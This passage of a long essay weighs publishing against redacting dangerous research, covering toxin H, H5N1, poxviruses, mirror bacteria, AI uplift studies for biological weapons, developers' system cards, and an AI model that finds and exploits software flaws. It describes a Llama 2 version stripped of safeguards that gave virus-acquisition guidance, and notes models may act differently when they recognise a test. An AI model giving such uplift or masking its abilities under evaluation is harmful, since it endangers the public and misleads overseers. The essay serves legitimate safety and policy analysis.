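Less than a year after receiving the strain, the CDC found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice, as GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. The toxin is a natural hybrid. One part resembles type F, but the part that antibodies recognise is very similar to type A, so antibodies against type A neutralise it. A new type is by definition one that existing antitoxins don't neutralise, so the result also undermined the claim that type H was new. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, who led the retest, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin, which she guessed may have been less potent.

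The discoverers kept part of their claim. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016) argued that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin only in very large amounts relative to the toxin. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, also reports that they are between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against it than against the standard types, depending on the antitoxin. The claim that no antitoxin works was still wrong, because existing ones do neutralise the toxin in large enough amounts.

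Readers in 2013 were also misinformed about who had judged the sequence too dangerous to print. CIDRAP reported at the time that, according to the journal's editorial, the scientists had consulted government agencies and "received approval" to publish without the sequence. George Korch, an official at the US health department, disputed this the following spring in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014). He wrote that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department admitted to NPR that it had wrongly told the media that federal agencies were behind the decision. Arnon had proposed withholding the sequence, and the journal's editors agreed on the understanding that he would share the data with reputable scientists.

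A specialist could still learn something from the redacted papers. Eric Johnson (2014), who had studied the bacteria for 30 years, pointed out in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* that combinations of antitoxins including those against types A and F had protected mice in the Californian team's own experiments. He concluded that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of A and F, and asked whether anyone had checked that the team's antitoxins worked. He was right about the hybrid, and his question about the antitoxins anticipated Maslanka's guess. But he couldn't confirm either suspicion until he had the strain, and he later helped to carry out the retest.

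Arnon's team withheld the sequence from the public and the bacteria from other laboratories, but only the first decision has a good defence. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but wanted everything published after a year or two. The usual worry about attackers doesn't explain why the CDC, which routinely handles dangerous microbes, had to wait more than two years for a strain. If the CDC had received the bacteria by the end of 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would have had its answer by the end of 2012, ten months before the papers appeared.

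The department told NPR and CIDRAP that it rarely finds anything that matters to national security and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. Arnon warned the journal's editors that anybody could request the sequence from the department under California's public records law, and he kept it off computer hard drives because he was worried about hackers. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had signed the editorial praising the redaction, still thought in 2015 that the journal had been right to print the warning without the sequence. But he said that Arnon's team should have sent the sequence to other researchers in confidence. Instead, scientists had to work it out again from the bacteria. The Food and Drug Administration's scientists published it in December 2014, after the CDC told them that antitoxin against type A worked against the new toxin.

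### The bird flu papers

Two years before the toxin papers, US advisers proposed a similar compromise for research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but it had killed about 59% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication.

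Accounts of the board's advice differ. Lewis and colleagues write that it recommended against publishing the papers, but the board says it recommended redacting them. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) reports that the board wanted journals to print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's members, who had been unanimous, confirmed this in January 2012 in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Another NIH statement that month said they had recommended that the manuscripts "not be published in full", which is different from recommending against publication.

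Redaction would have worked only if scientists who monitor flu could still get the details. The government said in December that it was setting up a secure way to provide them, but in March the board was still calling for one. The board had unanimously chosen redaction, but according to Casadevall and colleagues, all of whom had served on it, members had meanwhile learned that export controls and other obstacles made redaction unworkable. Journals would have to publish all of the methods and results or none.

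It met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority gave several reasons for changing course:

- The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not be of immediate use to an attacker.
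- New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
- If the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information, other countries might stop cooperating on flu.

The six dissenters read the same data and thought Fouchier's viruses appeared as lethal as the original strain, which would make the paper directly useful to someone planning harm. They also doubted the benefits, because they thought viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The board justified openness partly with unpublished data and a classified security briefing, so outsiders could not fully judge between the two sides.

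By then much of the information was already public. Fouchier had described his experiment at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Richard Ebright, a biologist who thought the government should never have funded the work, saw the reversal as a practical decision for this reason, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The head of NIH and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers were published that year. Flu researchers had paused such experiments in January, and in March the government issued a policy for spotting dangerous research earlier. That policy may be the most useful result, because the board had complained that a finished manuscript is a bad place to start looking for dangerous research. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument over publication largely unresolved.

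### Mousepox and horsepox

Journals printed two other alarming virus experiments in full, with no comparable attempt at redaction. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than war did, so the result raised the fear that someone could make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine.

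According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Such a warning helps careful scientists avoid an accident even if there is no vaccine or drug. Critics replied that a way to manipulate smallpox could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution said that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, secrecy would have hidden little from a skilled attacker, but careful scientists would also have had less need of the warning.

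Some experts credit the mousepox paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Secrecy might have prevented this defensive benefit. Lewis and colleagues are nevertheless more uneasy about mousepox than about toxin H. They think a toxin would be more useful for spreading terror than for killing people on a global scale, whereas vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. By their reasoning, publishing "to raise the alarm" needs a stronger justification when the worst outcome is that bad.

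In January 2018 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, published its method for building horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from manufactured pieces of DNA. Horsepox isn't known to harm people, and the team hoped to use it in a better vaccine. But the method is also relevant to smallpox, because the smallpox genome is already online. The experiment's success had been reported in 2017. The paper added practical knowledge of how to do it, which is often the hardest part to get. Lewis and colleagues cite the case as a sign that the present system for handling such research sometimes fails.

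### Secret molecules and public mirror bacteria

Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company used AI software to search for new medicines. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a conference on chemical weapons, they had it look for toxic ones instead. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. They published the result in 2022 but withheld the structures of the new molecules.

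Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity was only a prediction. As a check, they could safely report that the software had proposed several known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, which suggests that at least some of its other proposals were dangerous too. It doesn't show how many, or whether anyone could manufacture them. They pointed out that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. The idea itself drew attention, and a competent chemist with similar software might be able to replace the list they kept secret.

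In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists took the opposite approach and published a warning about "mirror life" in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many biological molecules can have a left-handed or right-handed form, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse forms. The group feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that it could spread through people, animals and plants.

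The authors had reason to think that this much detail was safe. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and they thought it would take at least a decade even with serious investment. They most needed to reach scientists who might build one with good intentions, rather than terrorists, and silence would have left those scientists to carry on. Several of the authors had pioneered the research themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell before the warning appeared, so her decision shows the effect of examining the mechanism rather than of publishing it.

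Sceptics could dispute the report's individual claims. Some existing antibiotics do not depend on handedness and might kill mirror bacteria, and chemists might be able to make mirror versions of others. The bacteria might also grow too slowly to outpace even a weakened immune response. Some scientists worried that a ban would restrict harmless research on mirror proteins and drugs, although the report did not object to that work. After reading the report, one analyst raised their estimate of the danger from effectively zero to about 10%.

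That analyst also expected the figure to fall. If people's estimates are well calibrated, nine out of ten dangers they give a 10% chance will turn out not to be real, so estimates of new risks should usually fall as evidence comes in. The estimated risk from toxin H fell, but only after other laboratories had the bacteria. With mirror life, anyone who knows enough biology can start looking for a mistake in the argument straight away.

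### Thousands of other papers

Even a well-judged redaction may achieve little if similar information is widely available. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such information on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025, then searched the titles and abstracts for worrying terms, such as the names of dangerous microbes, which left 2,361 papers. An AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times each. It flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria. If the remaining 1,361 papers were similar, the total flagged would be about 550, or 1% of the original collection.

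The figure is uncertain because Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the scores on a large scale, and GPT-4.1's three sets of scores did not agree well enough on any criterion to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flagged papers could depend heavily on the choice of model. The study also uses more than one name for some criteria. For example, the criterion called "weaponisation" in a chart is called "scaled production" in a table.

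A larger problem is that the models read only titles and abstracts, while redaction usually removes details from the body of a paper. The abstract of the toxin H paper would probably have scored highly because it announced a lethal toxin that no antitoxin could stop, but the paper omitted the sequence. Sharma and colleagues say they measured what information is available, not what anyone could do with it. Their count suggests that alarming topics are common in open biology, so an editor who withholds one more general finding probably gains very little. But the count doesn't show whether the flagged papers include the hardest missing piece of an attack. If the editor's paper is the only one that contains that piece, withholding it could be worthwhile even with 550 flagged papers openly available.

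### Attacks that did not happen

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to any of these discoveries, but four papers are too few to show that publishing them was safe. If the two papers on bird flu, the one on mousepox and the one on horsepox each had a 10% chance of leading to an attack by now, there would still be about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of them had. A 10% chance of an engineered smallpox attack would be far too great a risk to take for a journal article.

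The absence of attacks is no better evidence for secrecy. Toxin H is the only case here in which the same information was first secret and then public. Its sequence was withheld for 14 months and has been public since December 2014, with no known attack in either period. But by the time it was released, scientists knew that existing antitoxins worked, so the later period can't show what would have happened if the sequence had been published without a known antitoxin.

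These cases are also famous because people argued about them. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, some of those decisions may have prevented harm, but no one could write a case study of them. And if a team wrongly concluded that it had found something terrible and told nobody, other laboratories couldn't correct the error. They were able to correct the claims about toxin H because Arnon's team had announced the toxin and eventually gave up the strain.

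## Redacted studies of AI help with biological weapons

Other laboratories could not settle the argument about toxin H until they had the bacteria. Claims that AI helps people make biological weapons can be easier to check, because the main result of a good study is a comparison between two groups of people, which researchers can publish while withholding the dangerous answers. Several teams have tried this since 2023, but some of what they withheld was not dangerous.

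### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who can use an AI system with a control group who can't. Both groups can usually use the internet, because the researchers want to know what AI adds to a search engine. They pick participants who resemble the attacker they fear, such as novices with no laboratory training, and assign them to groups at random so that neither group starts out more skilled. Everyone attempts the same tasks, on a screen or in a laboratory. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI (blinding).

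If 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 without it, the success rate is 1.5 times as high with AI. But if AI made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one study in ten, so most researchers would not call the result firm. If each group had 1,000 people and the rates stayed the same, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Researchers therefore report a range of plausible values alongside the ratio. They can also register their plan before they see any results, which stops them from picking whichever measure suits them.

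Readers can judge most of this without seeing anything an attacker could use.

| Part of the study | What readers need | What can usually stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were, their training and how many dropped out | Their names |
| Control group | What each group could use, and for how long | Very little |
| Tasks | The skill each task tests, and how hard it is | The exact questions, if they are dangerous |
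| Grading | Who graded, whether they knew the groups, and the range of possible scores | Model answers and detailed marking schemes |
| Results | Successes and totals for each group, with the uncertainty | Participants' answers and chat transcripts |

The tasks are the hardest part to redact, because outsiders who can't see them can't tell whether they test any obstacle that stops real attackers. Researchers can publish a few harmless sample questions, or set a harmless task that needs the same skills. By contrast, leaving out the group sizes protects nobody and can make a result meaningless. "AI raised the success rate by 50%" could mean 30 successes against 20 in groups of 100, or three against two in groups of 10.

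### The 2023 claims and the missing control group

In 2023 a team from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, asked people with some training in biology to find out how to obtain and release a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download and modify. The ordinary version usually refused to answer, but the other, which the team had altered to remove its safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information. The team concluded that releasing more advanced models in this way would spread the knowledge needed to acquire such viruses, and proposed making developers liable for catastrophes.

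Nobody attempted the same exercise with only a search engine. When participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could have supplied the answer. They reported that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A specialist might be able to do that, but the paper was meant to be about non-specialists.

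Anthropic published even less about its own tests that year. It said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work slightly compared with internet access alone, and that this effect would probably become large within two or three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Congress the same warning. Anthropic's statement included no scores and didn't describe a control group, so readers couldn't tell how small the effect was or whether anyone had spent as long searching for the same information online.

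Claims like these soon reached policy papers. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in one such paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, about whether developers should release powerful models openly. 1a3orn looked for evidence that AI provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops attackers, but found none in the cited works. The best support came from Anthropic's statements, which rested on data that no outsider could see. Much of the rest led back to an earlier exercise in which students without scientific training had questioned chatbots, again with no control group. The Llama 2 study came out too late to be among these citations, but 1a3orn found the same fault in it.

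1a3orn also noted that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded many of the people involved, and suggested it might have paid for the conclusions it wanted. This part of the critique is weaker because, as a commenter pointed out, the same charity had funded the institute of a researcher who argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making such weapons. Other commenters objected that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky to release. 1a3orn accepted that the critique should have distinguished more carefully between present and future models, but thought the paper itself switched between the two.

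One of the SecureBio authors replied that a search-engine control would have made the Llama 2 study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons". The author agreed that without it the study did not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but still expected future models to do so. It is plausible that a capable model would help more than a search engine because it can explain an experiment as a tutor would, but the exercise provided little evidence for this. Another critic asked why anyone would run a small study of present models without a control group if the concern was about much better ones.

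Information hazards don't explain why the study had no control group. The team had left most details of the route out of its paper, and the author said this might allow it to run a control group afterwards, presumably because new participants couldn't look up the answer. 1a3orn complained that a revised version of the paper said training the altered model on virology papers had made almost no difference, but didn't compare the model with and without that training. An attacker would have learned nothing from the two scores.

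A SecureBio employee wrote that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they consider dangerous to share, and that critics should allow for this when they judge the field. But the employee conceded that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning it does publish, and should pay trusted opponents to work with it. This is a demanding standard for a small non-profit, but it is easier to defend when applied to a company that sells the product and can afford the tests.

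### Controlled tests on a screen

In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND published studies comparing people with and without AI help, as critics had asked. OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and set them written tasks about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored 0.88 points higher than those with the internet alone, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. RAND asked small teams to plan attacks with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Neither organisation published the participants' plans, an omission that is easy to justify. RAND also didn't name the chatbots, which made its study harder to compare with later ones.

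Two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. "In silico" means on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took the written tests, alternately with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most did one longer computing task, either with AI or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

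Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Those figures compare odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still large. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who had the internet but no AI. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, perhaps because the novices sometimes overruled good answers.

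Some of the tests are private, so readers can't inspect every question. Several of the study's authors also came from SecureBio, which developed the virology test, and this gives readers another reason to want examples. But the team published separate scores for each test and disclosed problems that help readers decide how much weight to give a result. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference (participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

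One of the study's most striking claims is less well supported. Its abstract states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but the results section gives that figure for participants with AI who gave "no indication of difficulty". Not mentioning a problem is different from reporting that there wasn't one, and readers can see this discrepancy without access to the chats.

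Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an attention hazard, because it tells people that AI lowers a barrier to dangerous biology. They published it anyway, without operational detail, because they thought hiding it would leave governments and developers unprepared. That seems right, since the finding gives an attacker no technique and many people had already said in public that chatbots might help.

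### The laboratory trial

An AI model's high score on test questions doesn't show that a novice could use it to do the laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by the research organisation METR (2026). The post's author helped run a trial to test whether such a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

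Most of the team worked for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Three were the core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

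Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

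The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so a headline that AI "didn't help" would overstate the result.

Some results on individual tasks hinted that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). AI users also finished this task about six days sooner. The team divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

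Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI would help at all. The researchers designed this analysis after they knew how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for the models and beginners in the trial.

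Incorrect advice seems to be one reason the effect was small. The chatbots often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said that the models would quickly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' transcripts. As Homeland Security Newswire summarises their analysis, it found that AI frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that missing hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. This matters for predictions about newer models, because developers may find it easier to correct bad advice than to teach a beginner steady hands through a chat window. (Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.)

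### What the trial disclosed

The trial needed little redaction because its tasks used unrelated materials that nobody could combine into a dangerous virus, and because the virus that participants made does not cause disease. Hong and colleagues could therefore publish the success criteria for each task, including the required purity and quantity. They also published their preregistration, statistical plan and analysis code. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing before it authorised the paper.

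This openness lets readers see decisions that a brief summary would have left out. For instance, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, because the participants had received only small amounts of DNA. The researchers explained this change, which could otherwise look suspicious, and they made it before they knew which participants had used AI. Readers can also see that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the makers of the models, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. The funders advised on the design but did not control it.

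Using harmless tasks also made the trial less like an attack. Nobody had to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or carry a single project from beginning to end. Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the trial did not cover releasing a weapon, which presents its own engineering problems. In Olvera's example, a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall. Olvera expects the odds to remain extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps.

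That conclusion depends on how many steps AI improves. If AI made two of the seven steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing the plan would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it did so for all seven, the chance would rise to about 9%. The trial showed no clear sign of such compounding. The team's model estimated that AI made success on the three core tasks together 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three separate increases of 1.42 times would have made it nearly 2.9 times as likely. The interval is too wide to rule out some compounding, and a real attack would include steps that nobody tested.

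The trial is also limited by the models it used. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and developers have since released much stronger systems. The best score on the virology troubleshooting test was about 44% in mid-2025. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. This rise doesn't show how a repeat of the trial would turn out, because earlier models had also beaten experts on the test without being much use to beginners in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They think that newer biology tools, and people with more practice at using chatbots, could produce a different result.

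### What AI companies leave out

Most evidence about the newest models comes from their developers, usually in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI reviewed what eight companies had published about biological risk. The review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently released nothing to show whether they had tested their models for this risk. Anthropic had published the most, with ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI had published four for o3 and o4-mini.

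Many of the tests were sets of questions whose design was already public, so readers could interpret the scores, though the models had almost reached the maximum on most of them. The other tests were much harder to assess. In one, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without Claude Opus 4. It said a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. The control group had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, and the system card did not explain whether scores could go above 100%. Anthropic also kept the marking scheme private.

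Epoch AI accepts that a marking scheme could reveal which plans work. But it doubts that information hazards explain all the secrecy, because companies also leave out facts that seem harmless, such as the highest possible score, who the testers were and how hard they tried to get the best out of the model. This is a strong objection, since knowing that a test has a maximum score of 100 wouldn't help anyone plan an attack. Companies may leave such facts out to save time or because nobody has asked for them. STREAM, a reporting standard for these tests, now calls for much of this information.

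Even so, Epoch AI thought that Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. The published tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but they made the danger plausible, and Anthropic claimed only that it could no longer rule that danger out. Readers need less evidence to accept added protections than to accept a claim that a model is safe without them. Unnecessary protections prevent some researchers from getting useful answers. Wrongly deciding that a model is safe enough without them could be far worse, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to make that mistake.

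### Threshold judgements in the newer cards

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its level 3 protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, but wrote in the model's February 2026 card that it did not believe level 4 safeguards were necessary. It had not yet officially defined those safeguards, although it had promised to do so by the time its models reached level 3, so readers couldn't know exactly what it had judged unnecessary.

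The card does offer some evidence. Anthropic asked experts to try to get the model's help with designing, producing and releasing a biological threat, and Google did the same with Gemini 3 Pro. In general, such models sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. In another test, on the screening of DNA orders, all the models Anthropic tested could design DNA that either assembled correctly or avoided detection, but none could reliably do both. Anthropic could report this without publishing the sequences, so readers learn which obstacle remained but have to trust that the testers tried hard enough to overcome it.

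Anthropic says it is "not sure" how far an improvement on its tests would translate into real attacks. It also says it has a limited understanding of who might carry out an attack and what they would need, partly because it can't access restricted information. According to Transformer, national security agencies hold some of that information. Readers therefore have to trust a judgement that Anthropic made without some of the relevant facts, and releasing more of its own transcripts would not supply those facts. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, so even a complete transcript could mislead readers.

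OpenAI had been similarly cautious in December 2025, when it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. Readers can't turn this judgement about a threshold into a probability or compare it directly with the 1.42-fold increase in the laboratory trial. The companies could make such comparisons easier by reporting how many people they tested, what the control group used, and how many in each group got past each obstacle.

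The same information would help settle the companies' dispute with Relman and Esvelt, who found chatbots' answers alarming. The companies replied that the facts were already public. Expert testers can find a frightening answer, but without a control group they can't show how much it adds to what a search engine would find. The companies can't show that it adds nothing just by pointing out that the facts are public, because a novice may not be able to find them or put them together.

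Researchers could test both sides' claims with a controlled study of attack planning, publish the grades and group sizes, and then destroy the plans. AI companies would probably help pay for such a study, as they did for the laboratory trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Company-funded research can still be credible, and readers have more reason to believe it if the researchers registered their study design in advance, chose their own tasks and could publish a result that the company disliked.

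## Self-replication and cyberattacks, where details can follow a fix

The case for keeping biological details secret depends largely on how long biological weaknesses take to fix. Software can usually be fixed faster, so security researchers tend to withhold details only temporarily. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, they privately tell the maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for the program) about a weakness, allow a set time for a fix, often about 90 days, and then publish.

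Suppose a maintainer needs 60 days to fix a flaw. If a researcher publishes the details immediately, attackers have 60 days to use them. Telling the maintainer privately first removes that window, unless someone else finds the flaw or users are slow to install the fix. The researcher also sets a deadline for publication, because some maintainers would otherwise do nothing. Once it passes, she publishes even if the flaw isn't fixed, and critics can check her claim in full.

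### Why biology has different habits

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, had worked in biosecurity for about a year when he compared it with computer security in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), a post on his website, jefftk. He writes that people in computer security try to break into any new system and publish tools that automate the search for flaws. When told "you don't need to know that", they try to find out. Kaufman thinks these habits have helped computer security a great deal but would be bad in biosecurity.

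He attributes the contrast to what happens after someone finds a weakness. Because people routinely publish software weaknesses, companies have learned to fix their products promptly. Other programmers learn to avoid the same mistake, and users can protect themselves fairly easily. In biology, there is no vendor to issue a fix, and even a specific fix can take years.

Kaufman also imagines a world in which the famous computer worms never happened and the few people who discovered common flaws kept quiet. In that world, driverless cars and robot surgeons run on software as insecure as early email programs, and nobody remembers how it works. Anyone who made a serious effort could cause immense destruction. He argues that bringing today's openness about flaws into that world would be a disaster, and he thinks biology is in a similar position.

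His example shows that openness is safe in software partly because decades of attacks and repairs came first. It is much less safe for an old program that nobody maintains, particularly if a hospital or power station still depends on it. Openness is safer for the few biological weaknesses that somebody can fix quickly, such as a DNA supplier's failure to screen its orders. Whether anyone can fix a weakness, and how soon, is a better test than whether it is in software or biology.

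### Thousands of flaws and a few hundred fixes

AI is straining coordinated disclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company thought the model too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 50 organisations.

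Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a working attack. The team also tested the model on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned these flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these were not 181 ways to take over an ordinary user's computer. Because Mozilla had fixed the flaws, the team could publish the comparison without putting Firefox users at risk.

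They could say much less about everything else. They claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws, of which maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1%, and acknowledged that readers would find some of this hard to verify. One such reader, flyingpenguin, complained in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that only seven of the 244 pages in the model's system card dealt with the claim that it was too dangerous to release. Those seven pages gave no baseline and none of the standard identifiers for known flaws. The Firefox test supplies a baseline, but most of the identifiers could not yet exist in April.

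Seven months later, readers could check more of the claim against Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
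| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which is good evidence that the model finds real flaws. But Anthropic engaged the firms, and it sends them the most serious findings first, so the rate may be lower among the rest. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure, presumably because maintainers have no reason to fix a flaw that isn't real.

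Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share will probably rise, since many reports are recent. But a publication deadline only speeds up a fix if the maintainer has time to make one, and a volunteer with 50 reports may not. Researchers who publish on schedule could help attackers before users have any protection, but repeatedly extending the deadline will give lazy companies less reason to hurry.

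Even a fix shows attackers which part of the program was faulty. Turning a flaw's public identifier and the record of its repair into a working attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can do this faster and more cheaply, without human help, so anyone who puts off an update is in more danger than before. The risk of disclosing details in software is therefore somewhat closer to the risk in biology than it was when Kaufman wrote, although software fixes, unlike vaccines, can be distributed by download.

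### How a hash seals a claim

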